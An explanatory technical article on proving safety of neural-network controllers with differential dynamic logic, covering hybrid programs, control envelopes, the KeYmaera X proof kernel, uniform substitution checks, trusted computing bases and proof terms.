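# Trusted proof checkers for safety proofs about learned controllers: what soundness and faithful specification require

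## What does a safety proof about a learned controller have to cover?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. A proof about software covers programs and data, but a proof about a car, an aircraft or a medical device must also cover physical motion, because whether a decision to accelerate is safe depends on where the vehicle then goes. In some newer designs, the decisions are made by a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training. It is usually a neural network that maps measured states, such as positions and speeds, to actions, such as braking. The network's weights are long lists of numbers with no readable meaning, so an engineer cannot inspect them as she would a hand-written rule.

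A machine of this sort is a hybrid system, which *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) describes as discrete code that acts in a continuous physical environment. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for stating and proving properties of such systems, and KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for dL. Only the prover's kernel, which is about 2,000 lines of code according to the developers' page, can create theorems. A person, a search program or a language model can propose proof steps, and the kernel checks them all in the same way.

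Several other things have to be true before a proof accepted by the prover shows that the car is safe. To identify them, we need to know exactly what the prover has accepted.

### Hybrid programs

A dL proof is about a hybrid program, which describes the controller and the physical motion in a small programming language. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives the language seven constructs.

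| Notation | Name | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `?Q` | test | the run continues if Q holds at this moment; otherwise the run does not count |
| `x := e` | assignment | x takes the value of e at once |
| `x := *` | nondeterministic assignment | x takes any real number at all |
| `x' = e & Q` | differential equation with a domain constraint | x changes continuously at rate e, for any length of time, as long as Q holds |
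| `a ∪ b` | choice | either a or b runs |
| `a; b` | sequence | a runs, then b |
| `a*` | loop | a runs zero or more times |

Ordinary programming constructs are combinations of these. For example, "if Q then a, else b" becomes `(?Q; a) ∪ (?¬Q; b)`, where only the branch whose test is true can continue.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, build a model of a water tank in steps. The tank's level x must never rise above a maximum m. Their first controller opens or closes two valves, which they model with assignments and choices. They then replace the valves with their effect, a flow f between −1 and 1 litre per second, written `f := *; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ 1)`. This idiom, which picks any number and then tests it, is common in dL models because it describes everything a controller may do without fixing what it will do. The physics is written `x' = f & x ≥ 0`, where `x' = f` means that the level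 changes at the rate of the flow, and the domain constraint `x ≥ 0` means that the level cannot be negative.

A differential equation may run for any length of time, so nothing in the model yet forces the controller to act again. Mitsch and Platzer add a stopwatch t that runs at rate 1, reset it after each decision and let the equation run only while t ≤ ε. The controller now acts at least every ε seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals. They also change the upper limit on the flow in the test from 1 to (m − x)/ε. Flow at this new limit would exactly fill the remaining space in ε seconds, so the tank cannot overflow before the next decision.

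The finished program is a loop. In each round, the controller picks a flow that passes the test, the stopwatch resets to zero, and the level then changes at the chosen rate for at most ε seconds.

The safety claim puts this program in square brackets. The formula [program]property means that the property holds after every run of the program. dL uses angle brackets to express that a system can reach a goal, since ⟨program⟩property means that the property holds after at least one run.

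*A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (Platzer, 2016) makes this precise. A state assigns a real number to every variable. A program stands for a set of pairs of states, each giving the start and end of a possible run. The formula [program]property is true in a state if the property is true in every end state paired with it, and a formula is valid if it is true in all states. Requiring the property after every run also covers what happens during the motion. A differential equation may stop after any duration, including zero, and a loop after any number of rounds, so every moment of the motion is the end of some run.

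Under the same definition, a run that fails a test, or that would have to leave a domain constraint, has no end state, so the safety formula doesn't cover it. In Platzer's introductory example, a car brakes or accelerates under the domain constraint v ≥ 0, and the formula asserts that v ≥ 0 always holds. The formula is valid, but v ≥ 0 was already an assumption of the model. In the water tank's property, the lower limit on the level is also assumed, through the domain constraint, while the upper limit comes from the controller's test.

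### A car on a line

Prebet and colleagues also use an example they call "cartoonishly simplified", which is enough to illustrate most of the questions about such proofs. A car has position p on a line and must keep p above 0, as if there were a wall at 0. Its controller sets the speed v at least every T seconds, and each change takes effect immediately. Negative speeds move the car towards the wall.

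The control envelope is a nondeterministic description of all the actions that the proof permits:

`ctrl: v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0)`

The expression p + Tv is the position the car would reach if it kept speed v for the full T seconds. The controller may choose any speed for which that position is still positive. The plant, the part of the model that describes the physical motion, is

`plant: t := 0; {p' = v, t' = 1 & t ≤ T}`

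and the theorem is

`T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0`

In words: if the car starts at a positive position, then however many rounds of decision and motion follow, its position stays positive.

The proof goes through an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every control cycle preserves. Here p > 0 itself will do, together with T > 0, which never changes. It holds at the start by assumption. Suppose it holds at the beginning of some cycle and the controller picks a speed that passes the test. After s seconds, with s between 0 and T, the car is at p + sv, and

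p + sv = (1 − s/T)·p + (s/T)·(p + Tv).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the current position and the position after the full T seconds. The first is positive by the invariant and the second by the test, so the average is positive whatever s is. The next cycle therefore also begins with p > 0, and the same argument applies to any number of cycles, so the result has no time limit. The KeYmaera X kernel reduces the formula to a purely arithmetic statement much like the one above, using axioms that it instantiates by a rule called uniform substitution.

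For example, if p = 2 metres and T = 0.5 seconds, the test is 2 + 0.5v > 0, so v must exceed −4 metres per second. At exactly −4, the car would be at 0 when the half-second ends, which violates the property. A velocity of −3 is permitted and brings the car to 0.5, where the test requires v > −1. The maximum permitted approach speed falls as the car nears the wall. Standing still passes the test at every positive position, so the controller always has at least one legal move. This is worth checking in any envelope, because if no velocity ever passed, every run would stop at its first decision and the theorem would hold only because the car never moved.

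A parked car also satisfies this theorem perfectly well. It is a claim about avoiding the wall and contains nothing about arriving anywhere.

### Why testing and bounded analysis fall short

If a controller always sets v = −0.1 and the car starts at p = 2, the car reaches the wall after twenty seconds. A ten-second simulation ends safely at p = 1, and a nineteen-second one also ends before the collision. Checking the controller against the envelope finds the fault without a simulation, because with T = 0.5 the speed −0.1 fails the test for every p up to 0.05.

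A longer run would have caught this controller, but longer runs can still miss failures, because the car can start at infinitely many positions and a network may react badly to only a handful of them. *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* (Platzer, 2018) contrasts a proof, which covers infinitely many behaviours, with any finite amount of testing. Prebet and colleagues trained a highway-driving network that had 0 crashes in 1,000 test runs, but they then found crashes with the help of verification.

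Reachability analysis is much stronger than testing because it covers every state in a starting set, not just a sample. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how it works for a system with a neural controller. The analyst starts with a set of states, often a box that gives a range for each variable. A tool then computes a second set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach one step later, and repeats the computation from there. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the system is proved safe from every state in the original set, but only for the number of steps computed. In an example from *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), a network trained to imitate a conventional controller drives the system, and the analysis covers 10 steps, or 1.0 second.

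A guarantee that covers one second may be enough for a brief manoeuvre, but it is very little for a car on a motorway. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, whose safety must not depend on how long the trip is. Extending the guarantee gets harder with each step because errors accumulate. Each computed set of reachable states is somewhat larger than the true one, the excess carries into the next step, and after enough steps the set may touch the unsafe region even though the car never would. Teuber and colleagues found that this kind of approximation error stopped existing tools from giving unlimited-time guarantees on their case studies. An analyst can sometimes avoid the problem by showing that the computed set comes back inside the set she started from, but she has then found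 an invariant, and dL uses invariants from the outset.

The stronger result, called an infinite-horizon guarantee, is that the system stays safe for as long as it operates. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya et al., 2026) illustrates it with a car that drives along a straight road in a crosswind. If the wind shifts by no more than 1 per unit of time, and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road. The guarantee has no time limit and lasts for as long as these two assumptions about the world hold.

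### From every permitted controller to one network

The theorem about the car on a line covers infinitely many controllers at once, namely all those whose every choice passes the test. It does not identify any of them. Whether a given controller belongs to the family is a separate question, which for simple formulas one can settle by hand. With T = 0.5:

| Controller | Positions at which its speed passes the test |
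|---|---|
| v = 0 | every p > 0 |
| v = −p | every p > 0, since p − 0.5p = 0.5p |
| v = −0.1 | only p > 0.05 |
| v = −3 | only p > 1.5 |
| v = −2p | none, since p − p = 0 |

A neural network that reads p and outputs v is one more row in this table, except that nobody can fill in the right-hand column by looking at it. Prebet and colleagues write down what has to be true. If v⁺ is the network's output for position p, then

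p > 0 → p + T·v⁺ > 0

must hold for every p. On the left stands the invariant, which limits the question to positions the car can actually reach under the envelope. On the right is the test from the envelope, now applied to the network's choice. Engineers can check this test at each decision while the car drives, with a small program called a controller monitor, or they can try to prove the whole implication before the car moves, with a network verifier.

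The condition could not have been derived from the network alone. Even if someone proves that a network never outputs a speed below −1, whether that is safe depends on the position, on T and on how the car moves, none of which the network contains. For this reason, Teuber and colleagues object to analyses that check a network's inputs and outputs but leave out the physical system. Such checks become useful once a proof about the physics has supplied the property to check.

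Daggitt and colleagues put the division of labour into one line. Call the network N, the conventional software around it S and the physical world W. The goal is a safety property Φ of the three together, and the proof splits into two parts:

ψ(N) and ∀f. ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

The first part is that this particular network satisfies a condition ψ. The second is a theorem that the whole system is safe with any controller f that satisfies ψ. The dL theorem about the car is the second part. In the crosswind example, ψ requires that whenever the current and previous sensor readings, x₀ and x₁, both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the controller's output plus 2x₀ − x₁ is strictly within 1.25 of zero. This condition does not include the wind or the edge of the road, because the theorem already accounts for them, so a tool that can analyze only networks can be used to prove the first part.

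Realistic envelopes have more branches than the car's. In the cruise-control example of Teuber and colleagues, full braking is always permitted, while zero acceleration and other values within the engine's limits are each permitted under a condition on distance and speed. A controller that always braked fully would satisfy this envelope but be useless. Leaving the envelope wide lets training optimize for comfort or fuel economy within it.

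### From an accepted proof to a safe car

Even after the kernel has accepted the theorem about the envelope and a network verifier has reported success, the conclusion that the car is safe still depends on all of the following.

1. The kernel is sound, meaning that it accepts only proofs of true statements.
2. The arithmetic is correct, so that the procedures which settle the remaining formulas about real numbers answer "true" only when the formula is true.
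3. The network satisfies its condition at every state in the invariant, including states that nobody sampled.
4. The join between the two proofs is correct: what the verifier established about the network is exactly what the dL theorem requires, with the same variables, units and scaling.
5. The code that runs in the car matches the proof, even though it computes with rounded machine numbers and the proof is about exact real ones.
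6. The formal property captures what people mean by safety in this setting.
7. The model includes the real behaviour, so that every motion the car can make, with its delays, disturbances and sensor errors, is a run of the hybrid program.

Together these make up the trusted computing base in a broad sense, meaning everything that must be correct for the final claim to follow. Work in other fields that rely on proof checkers describes the trusted base similarly. *Pre-QED* (2026), which concerns proofs that software libraries run without memory errors, includes a faithful formal model of the processor and operating system, a sound proof checker, and the compiler, operating system and hardware that the checker runs on. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026), a survey of tools for a branch of cryptography, traces the trusted base to two sources, the proof tools and the target of the proof.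 The target includes what people chose to model, which specification they treated as the truth, and how far the running code departs from the model.

For controllers, the two corresponding properties are soundness and specification faithfulness. A checker is sound if every theorem it accepts is mathematically true. Suppose the car's test is weakened from p + Tv > 0 to p + Tv ≥ 0. The theorem becomes false, because from p = 2 with T = 0.5 the test now permits a speed of −4, which takes the car to exactly 0. A prover that accepted this version would be unsound, and one could show this by arithmetic alone, without examining a car.

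A specification is faithful if its formal statement matches both the intended safety property and the physical system. A proof can be correct even when its specification is not faithful. The original theorem lets the car approach at −3 metres per second from p = 2. Half a second later the car is at p = 0.5, where the envelope requires a velocity above −1 metre per second. The model lets the velocity change instantly. A real car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 0.9 metres to stop from that speed, so it hits the wall. The theorem remains true because the real car's motion is not a run of the hybrid program. The safety property can also be wrong. If p marks the centre of a car four metres long, the bumper touches the wall at p = 2, even though p > 0 still holds. Prebet and colleagues allow for this in their highway model by requiring the positions of two cars to differ by at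 least a car's length.

Further mathematics can in principle rule out unsoundness, since the checker and the logic are both formal objects. Faithfulness relates a formal statement to a physical machine or a human intention, so no proof inside dL can settle it. Mitsch and Platzer write that if the real system does not fit the model, "all bets are off". The running code is an intermediate case. One can give a program a formal meaning and prove things about it, but *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* notes that even the monitors derived from a dL model are not obviously executable, because they compute over real numbers.

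*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) shows one way to handle the gap between a model and the running system. It studies the part of Autoware, an open-source driving platform, that makes a vehicle follow a planned path. This component has no neural network, but a direct model of it was still hard to prove anything about in KeYmaera X, partly because of the trigonometric functions in the steering. Ishii instead proved safety and liveness for a simpler model that he expected to cover the same behaviour. He then monitored simulated drives to check whether Autoware's code stayed within that model. In those drives, the vehicle reached its targets to within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 metres per second. The theorem holds for every run of the simpler model, but the evidence that Autoware behaves like the model comes from the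 recorded drives.

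## How does a small kernel check a proof about differential equations?

A program that searches for proofs about hybrid systems is large and changes with each release. It generates candidate invariants, solves differential equations and tries several strategies in parallel. KeYmaera X lets only its kernel create theorems, so that a bug elsewhere in the code can't turn a false claim about a car into a theorem. This design is named after LCF, a theorem prover from the 1970s.

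### Who can create a theorem

Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues built the prover they introduced in *KeYmaera X* (2015) around a data object they call a proof certificate. A certificate records a conclusion and the premises it still depends on. For example, the rule for proving "P and Q" gives a certificate with that conclusion and the premises P and Q, while an axiom gives a certificate with no premises. A formula is a theorem once it is the conclusion of a certificate with no premises left. Code outside the kernel can read certificates, but only the kernel can make them.

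A tactic is a program outside the kernel that selects which of these functions to call and in what order. If it contains a bug, it may attempt a step whose conditions do not hold, but the kernel will reject that step. It may also prove something other than what the user wanted, but the certificate will show what was proved, and no false formula becomes a theorem in either case.

Fulton and colleagues illustrate this with a car that accelerates at rate A or coasts. With x for the position, the claim that it never rolls backwards is

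`v ≥ 0 ∧ A > 0 → [((a := A ∪ a := 0); {x' = v, v' = a})*] v ≥ 0`

Their tactic for this formula first turns the conditions before the arrow into assumptions. It then handles the loop with the invariant v ≥ 0, which leaves three goals: to show that the invariant holds at the start, that each iteration preserves it, and that it implies the property. For the second goal, the tactic splits the program at the semicolon and then at the choice. One remaining goal is to show that v ≥ 0 stays true throughout the motion `x' = v, v' = A`. Each of these operations takes several kernel steps.

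The kernel has the following parts.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Data types | represent formulas, hybrid programs and certificates |
| Axioms | serve as starting points that need no proof; the 2015 version had 49, and 17 derived ones |
| Uniform substitution | turns an axiom into the instance that a proof needs |
| Renaming | changes variable names, so that an axiom about x also applies to v |
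| Propositional sequent calculus | handles "and", "or", "not" and "if", with assumptions on one side and goals on the other |
| Arithmetic interface | passes formulas about real numbers to outside tools and takes in their answers |

The sequent calculus is unnecessary in theory, but Fulton and colleagues include it because its code is easy to check and it makes proof search much faster. It also covers Skolemization, a step that proves a claim for all x by proving it for a fresh symbol with no assumptions about it. The outside tools decide arithmetic by quantifier elimination. The prover stores each result as a lemma, which a user can check with a second tool.

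Two things outside this list can still undermine a theorem. One is Scala, the language the prover is written in. Fulton and colleagues acknowledge that the prover depends on Scala working correctly, just as Isabelle, an older prover with an LCF design, depends on Standard ML. The other is the parser, which reads the user's formula from a file. If it misread a bracket, the kernel would prove a different formula from the one the user wrote. KeYmaera X therefore prints the parsed formula, checks that the printed text parses back to the same formula, and treats the printed version as the theorem. A user who compares the printed version with what she meant doesn't have to trust that the parser read her file correctly.

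### Concrete axioms instead of schemata

Textbooks usually present a logic with axiom schemata. A schema is a pattern such as φ ∧ ψ → φ, and every way of filling in φ and ψ gives an axiom, so a single schema stands for infinitely many. Many schemata are correct only under side conditions. Earlier versions of dL had one for differential equations with a known solution y(t):

`[x' = θ]φ ↔ ∀t ≥ 0 [x := y(t)]φ`

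The axiom schema for solving differential equations replaces the motion with a jump to where the motion would be at time t. As Platzer points out, this is sound only if y(t) really solves the equation, y(0) is the initial value of x, and the variable t is fresh, meaning not already in use. The formula does not express these conditions, so a prover needs code to check them. Other schemata have different conditions, which need their own code. In KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, such checks were scattered through the implementation of the proof rules, and a mistake in any of them could have made the prover unsound.

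KeYmaera X instead stores each axiom as one ordinary formula. The axiom for choice is

`[a ∪ b]p(x̄) ↔ [a]p(x̄) ∧ [b]p(x̄)`

where a and b are symbols for arbitrary programs, p is a symbol for an arbitrary property, and x̄ stands for all the variables. A property holds after every run of "a or b" exactly if it holds after every run of a and after every run of b. In the slides of their conference talk, Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) show the file that contains the axioms, which are almost verbatim copies of the ones in the published papers. The resemblance is deliberate. Nobody can prove the axioms inside the system that assumes them, so people have to inspect them, and that is easier when the stored text looks like the text in the paper.

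To use the choice axiom, the prover replaces its symbols. If a becomes `x := 4`, b becomes `x := 5` and p(x̄) becomes x > 3, the result is

`[x := 4 ∪ x := 5] x > 3 ↔ [x := 4] x > 3 ∧ [x := 5] x > 3`

Because of this simplicity, what a user would recognize as one step now takes several axioms. Platzer accepts this in *A Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, the shorter conference version of his paper, because tactics can combine the axioms, and a mistake in a tactic cannot make the prover unsound. However, the prover's soundness now depends on replacing symbols correctly.

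### The substitution rule and its check

Uniform substitution is a rule for inferring σ(φ) from a proved formula φ, where σ replaces function, predicate and program symbols everywhere at once. It works because a valid formula is true whatever its symbols mean. Replacing a predicate symbol p with a particular property amounts to choosing one of those meanings, so the result should be true too. This reasoning fails if the replacement mentions a variable whose value changes partway through the formula, because p then means different things in different places.

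The axiom for assignment shows how this can go wrong:

`[x := f]p(x) ↔ p(f)`

In words, p holds of x after x takes the value f exactly if p holds of f now. Let f become 1 and let p(·) become (· = 1), where the dot marks the place of the argument. The result is `[x := 1] x = 1 ↔ 1 = 1`, and both sides are true. Now let p(·) become (x = 1) instead, which ignores the argument and mentions x directly. The result would be

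`[x := 1] x = 1 ↔ x = 1`

The left side is true in every state, since the program has just set x to 1. The right side is true only if x was already 1, so the equivalence is false when x = 0. A prover that accepted it could derive x = 1 for every x, and therefore 0 = 1. From that contradiction it could prove any safety claim about any car.

The kernel prevents this with a check called admissibility. A variable is free in an expression if the expression's value depends on it, and a program binds a variable if running the program may change it. For a formula [α]φ, the check requires that

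FV(σ) ∩ BV(σ(α)) = ∅

Here FV(σ) is the set of free variables in the replacements for symbols that occur in φ, and BV(σ(α)) is the set of variables that the program binds after the substitution. The same condition applies to quantifiers, which bind their own variable, and to the later parts of a sequence. Variables that come in through the argument of p do not count, because the axiom already contains them. If the check fails, the substitution has no result and the rule does not apply. In the bad example, the replacement x = 1 has the free variable x, which the program `x := 1` binds, so the kernel rejects the substitution.

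Platzer proves that this check is enough. For any state, he gives each symbol the meaning that its replacement has in that state, and shows that σ(φ) is true there if and only if φ is true under these meanings. The difficult case is [α]φ, where φ has to hold in a later state. That state can differ from the original one only in variables that α binds. The check ensures that no replacement inside φ depends on those variables, so every symbol in φ keeps its meaning.

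For safety proofs, another axiom shows even more plainly what the check prevents:

`p → [a]p`

Here p has no argument, so it stands for a fact that the program cannot affect. If that fact is true before the program runs, it stays true. When a is `x' = −1`, the kernel lets p be replaced by y ≥ 0 but not by x ≥ 0, because the program changes x. Replacing p with x ≥ 0 would give `x ≥ 0 → [x' = −1] x ≥ 0`, which would mean that a car driving towards a wall never reaches it. Without this check, the axiom would prove that any system that is safe now stays safe whatever it does.

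The check depends on the kernel correctly calculating which variables are free and which are bound. In Platzer's calculation, a variable that is free in φ stays free in [α]φ unless the program α writes to it on every path. In `[x := 1 ∪ y := 2] x ≥ 1`, for example, the program binds x, but the truth of the formula still depends on the initial x because the second branch never writes to it. The calculation may count too many variables as free, such as x in x² − x², which is always 0. This can make the kernel refuse a correct step, but missing a free variable can make it accept a false one.

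Substitution into unfinished proofs needs an extra restriction. In an example of Platzer's, someone starts from the unproved premise f(x) = 0, replaces f by the constant 1 to get 1 = 0, and concludes something absurd. This is harmless, since f(x) = 0 is not true for every f and so cannot be proved. But if she could then replace f by 0 throughout the unfinished proof, the premise would become 0 = 0, which is true, and the absurd conclusion would be proved. Platzer allows substitution into a whole inference only if its conclusion holds under every meaning of the symbols that makes its premises hold, and the replacements introduce no free variables.

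Some useful schemata cannot be written this way. The Barcan schema, `∀x [α]p(x) → [α]∀x p(x)`, is sound only if x does not occur in α, and a program symbol a cannot express that restriction. If α is `x := 0` and p(x) is x ≥ 0, the left side is true and the right side is false. Platzer leaves the schema out of his calculus and still proves the calculus relatively complete, which means that it can derive every valid dL formula from valid facts about differential equations.

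### The axioms for differential equations

An invariant argument about motion needs rates of change, but a dL formula is true or false in a single state, where nothing has a rate. Platzer therefore treats x' as another variable, which holds the current rate of change of x while a differential equation runs. He defines the differential (θ)' of an expression θ as the sum, over each variable x in θ, of x' times the partial derivative of θ with respect to x. For example, (x·x)' equals x'·x + x·x', which depends only on the values of x and x' in one state. Platzer proves that (θ)' equals the time derivative of θ whenever a differential equation is running. The differential of a comparison, (θ ≥ η)', means (θ)' ≥ (η)'.

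The table gives the five main axioms for a single equation, and they generalize to systems of equations. D abbreviates `x' = f(x) & q(x)`, where q is the domain constraint.

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening | `[D] q(x)` | The motion never leaves its domain. |
| Cut | `[D] r(x) → ([D] p(x) ↔ [D ∧ r(x)] p(x))` | A condition that always holds during the motion may join the domain constraint. |
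| Effect | `[D] p(x, x') ↔ [D][x' := f(x)] p(x, x')` | During the motion, x' already equals f(x), so assigning f(x) to it changes nothing. |
| Invariant | `(q(x) → [D] (p(x))') → ([D] p(x) ↔ [?q(x)] p(x))` | If the differential of p holds throughout, p holds throughout exactly if it holds at the start. |
| Ghost | `[D] p(x) ↔ ∃y [D, y' = a(x)·y + b(x)] p(x)` | A new variable y with its own equation may join the one in D. |

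The cut axiom lets a proof proceed in stages, each using the facts already proved. A proof must establish `[D] r(x)` before adding r to the domain constraint. Otherwise, the new constraint would discard every run that violates r, and the resulting theorem would hold for the same reason that v ≥ 0 was trivial in the braking car above.

An example shows the purpose of the ghost axiom. Suppose a car at position x approaches a wall at 0 with velocity −x, so it slows as it gets closer and never arrives. The claim is `x > 0 → [x' = −x] x > 0`. The invariant axiom alone cannot prove it, because the differential of the property requires x' ≥ 0 and here x' is −x, which is negative. The ghost axiom allows the proof to add a variable y with y' = y/2, starting at a value for which x·y² = 1. The differential of x·y² is x'·y² + 2x·y·y', which equals −x·y² + x·y², or 0. So x·y² remains 1, which is possible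 only if x is positive.

The new equation must have the form a(x)·y + b(x) because its solution has to last as long as the original motion. Suppose the axiom allowed y' = y². Starting from y = 1, y grows without limit as time approaches 1, so no run of the combined system lasts a full second. A car that starts at 0 with `x' = 1` would then never pass x = 2 in the combined system, although it passes x = 2 after two seconds in the original one. Substituting y for a(x) could produce this equation, but the differential equation binds y, so the ordinary admissibility check rejects the substitution without any special code for the axiom.

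### A complete proof, step by step

With these axioms we can check the goal that the tactic for the accelerating car left behind, under the slightly weaker assumption A ≥ 0:

`A ≥ 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 → [x' = v, v' = A] v ≥ 0`

The steps run backwards, from the goal to things already known.

1. The sequent calculus moves A ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 to the assumptions. The goal is now `[x' = v, v' = A] v ≥ 0`.
2. The invariant axiom, with v ≥ 0 for p and "true" for the domain constraint, splits this goal. One part is that v ≥ 0 holds at the start, which is an assumption. The other is `[x' = v, v' = A] (v ≥ 0)'`.
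3. The differential (v ≥ 0)' means (v)' ≥ (0)'. The axioms for differentials turn (v)' into v' and (0)' into 0, and a further rule lets the kernel replace a formula by an equivalent one inside a larger formula. This leaves `[x' = v, v' = A] v' ≥ 0`.
4. The effect axiom inserts the rates from the differential equation, which gives `[x' = v, v' = A][x' := v][v' := A] v' ≥ 0`.
5. The assignment axiom, renamed to apply to v', turns `[v' := A] v' ≥ 0` into A ≥ 0. The assignment to x' disappears in the same way, since A ≥ 0 does not mention x'. The goal is now `[x' = v, v' = A] A ≥ 0`.
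6. The axiom `p → [a]p`, with A ≥ 0 for p, reduces this to A ≥ 0, which is an assumption. The motion binds x, x', v and v' but not A, so the substitution is admissible.

No premise remains, and the kernel has a certificate for the formula. The proof never solves the equation and never calls an arithmetic tool.

A tactic might try to skip steps 2 to 5 by applying `p → [a]p` straight after step 1, with v ≥ 0 for p. The kernel rejects this because the motion binds v, even though the formula is true here. If the kernel accepted it, the same shortcut would also prove that speed never becomes negative for a car braking at 5 metres per second squared, modelled by `v' = −5`. That is false, because a car starting at 2 metres per second in this model has negative speed after 0.4 seconds. A tactic that follows the proper steps for the braking car fails because it would have to prove −5 ≥ 0.

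Most proofs end in arithmetic. In one of Platzer's examples, the claim is `x·x ≥ 1 → [x' = x³] x·x ≥ 1`. The same sequence of axioms reduces it to x³·x + x·x³ ≥ 0, which is true because the left side equals 2x⁴, which is never negative. The solution of the differential equation reaches infinity in finite time, but the proof uses only the rate at which x·x changes.

When a differential equation has a simple solution, KeYmaera X can use it without trusting the solver that found it. For a car with constant acceleration a, an outside solver returns v = v₀ + at and x = x₀ + v₀t + (a/2)t². Platzer shows how to treat these equations as guesses. KeYmaera X adds a clock t with the ghost axiom, then uses the cut axiom to add each equation to the domain constraint, but only after proving with the invariant axiom that both sides change at the same rate. For the velocity, that means proving a = a·1. If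 the solver had returned at² in place of (a/2)t², the check on x would require v = v₀ + 2at, which contradicts the velocity already established, and the proof would fail. The old schema relied on the solver's answer without checking it.

### How small the kernel is

The best-known evidence for the benefit of this design is that KeYmaera X has much less soundness-critical code than KeYmaera. In their slides, Fulton and colleagues put the amount at 1,682 lines for KeYmaera X and 65,989 for KeYmaera, about 39 times as many.

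| System | Soundness-critical lines, as reported in 2015 |
|---|---|
| HOL Light | 396 |
| KeYmaera X | 1,682 |
| Isabelle/Pure | 8,113 |
| Coq | 20,000 |
| Flow* | 25,000 |
| KeY | 51,328 |
| KeYmaera | 65,989 |
| SpaceEx | 100,000 |

HOL Light, Isabelle and Coq are general-purpose provers. Flow* and SpaceEx analyze reachability, and KeY is the program prover from which KeYmaera was developed. According to the slides, the figures are self-reported estimates "to be taken with a grain of salt", because the systems differ in language, style and capability. The comparison between the two KeYmaera provers is the most informative, since both prove dL formulas about hybrid systems, although the new prover's developers did the counting.

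The kernel's 1,682 lines of Scala do not include parsing and printing, which the paper counts separately at about 1,700 lines. They also exclude the arithmetic tools, which are separate programs and can be far larger than the kernel. Someone would have to read those 1,682 lines to check the handling of dL itself, but the trusted computing base of a finished safety proof is much larger.

The current figure of about 2,000 lines is less precise. It comes from the KeYmaera X site, which lists 5.1 as the latest release but does not tie the number to any release. Two of the developers used the same round figure in 2016, and the kernel has changed since. Release 4.8, for example, brought what the site calls a restructured and reviewed microkernel. The order of magnitude is probably still right, but the figure should not be taken as a measurement of version 5.1.

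The kernel is small enough that formal methods can feasibly be applied to it. Fulton and colleagues thought in 2015 that its theory could be formalized in a general-purpose proof assistant, and researchers later produced machine-checked proofs that the calculus is sound.

### Proofs that another program could recheck

A certificate in KeYmaera X shows that the kernel derived a formula, but it is an object in the memory of a running program. Someone who receives only the theorem has to trust that program or run the whole proof again. In *A Logic of Proofs for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2016), Fulton and Platzer proposed writing the proof as a separate expression, called a proof term. Their logic adds formulas of the form e : φ, which mean "e is a proof of φ".

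The terms follow the steps of a dL proof. There is a constant for each axiom and one for each true statement of real arithmetic. Other terms combine two proofs into a proof of a conjunction, apply an implication, use an equivalence in either direction, or record a substitution or a renaming. The claim `[x := 0 ∪ x := 1] x ≥ 0`, for instance, has the proof term

`σ₁i∪ •← ((σ₂i:= •← j₀) ∧ (σ₃i:= •← j₁))`

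Here i∪ and i:= are the constants for the choice and assignment axioms, σ₁ to σ₃ are the substitutions that instantiate them, j₀ and j₁ stand for the arithmetic facts 0 ≥ 0 and 1 ≥ 0, and •← uses an equivalence from right to left. A checker works from the inside out. The instance `[x := 0] x ≥ 0 ↔ 0 ≥ 0`, together with 0 ≥ 0, gives `[x := 0] x ≥ 0`. The same step with 1 gives the other branch, the ∧ joins the two, and the choice axiom turns the conjunction into the claim. The checker does not need to search for anything, because the term already contains every substitution.

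Fulton and Platzer prove that whenever e : φ is a theorem of their logic, dL has a proof of φ. In their view, a user could also reuse a colleague's lemma without repeating a computationally intensive search or trusting the colleague. The arithmetic constants would show exactly where a proof relies on an outside decision procedure, so a reviewer could examine those places separately.

A second program, written by other people, could check the same term, which is useful for a safety case. A bug in the KeYmaera X kernel would then go unnoticed only if the second checker had a matching one. Both programs would start from the same axioms, however, so the second checker would not protect against a false axiom. Fulton and Platzer did not have such a program. Their own checker was an unfinished extension of KeYmaera X, and they noted that proofs which use the kernel's sequent calculus or Skolemization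 might not have terms in their logic.

They also considered encoding dL in Coq, which already has proof terms. This would have helped only if they also formalized dL's soundness proof in Coq, which they expected to take considerable effort. They doubted that it was worth it, because Coq's kernel was about ten times the size of the KeYmaera X kernel it would be checking. The comparison favours KeYmaera X less than it seems to, because, as they acknowledge, far more people have examined Coq's kernel. They also concede that the size argument is weaker against HOL Light and Lean, whose kernels are comparable in size to KeYmaera X's.

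### Other logics on the same kind of kernel

Most of the kernel does not depend on its particular axioms, so the same design can serve other logics. Supporting a new logic requires new data types, new axioms, and definitions of free and bound variables for its new operators. Logicians have worked out these additions for at least three extensions of dL, which are at different stages of implementation.

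| Logic | What it adds | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Differential game logic | an opponent who makes some of the choices | KeYmaera X describes itself as a prover for hybrid games |
| Differential refinement logic | comparisons between two hybrid programs | the core, in a separate branch of KeYmaera X |
| dL for communicating hybrid programs | parallel programs that exchange messages | a published calculus; the sources here report no implementation |

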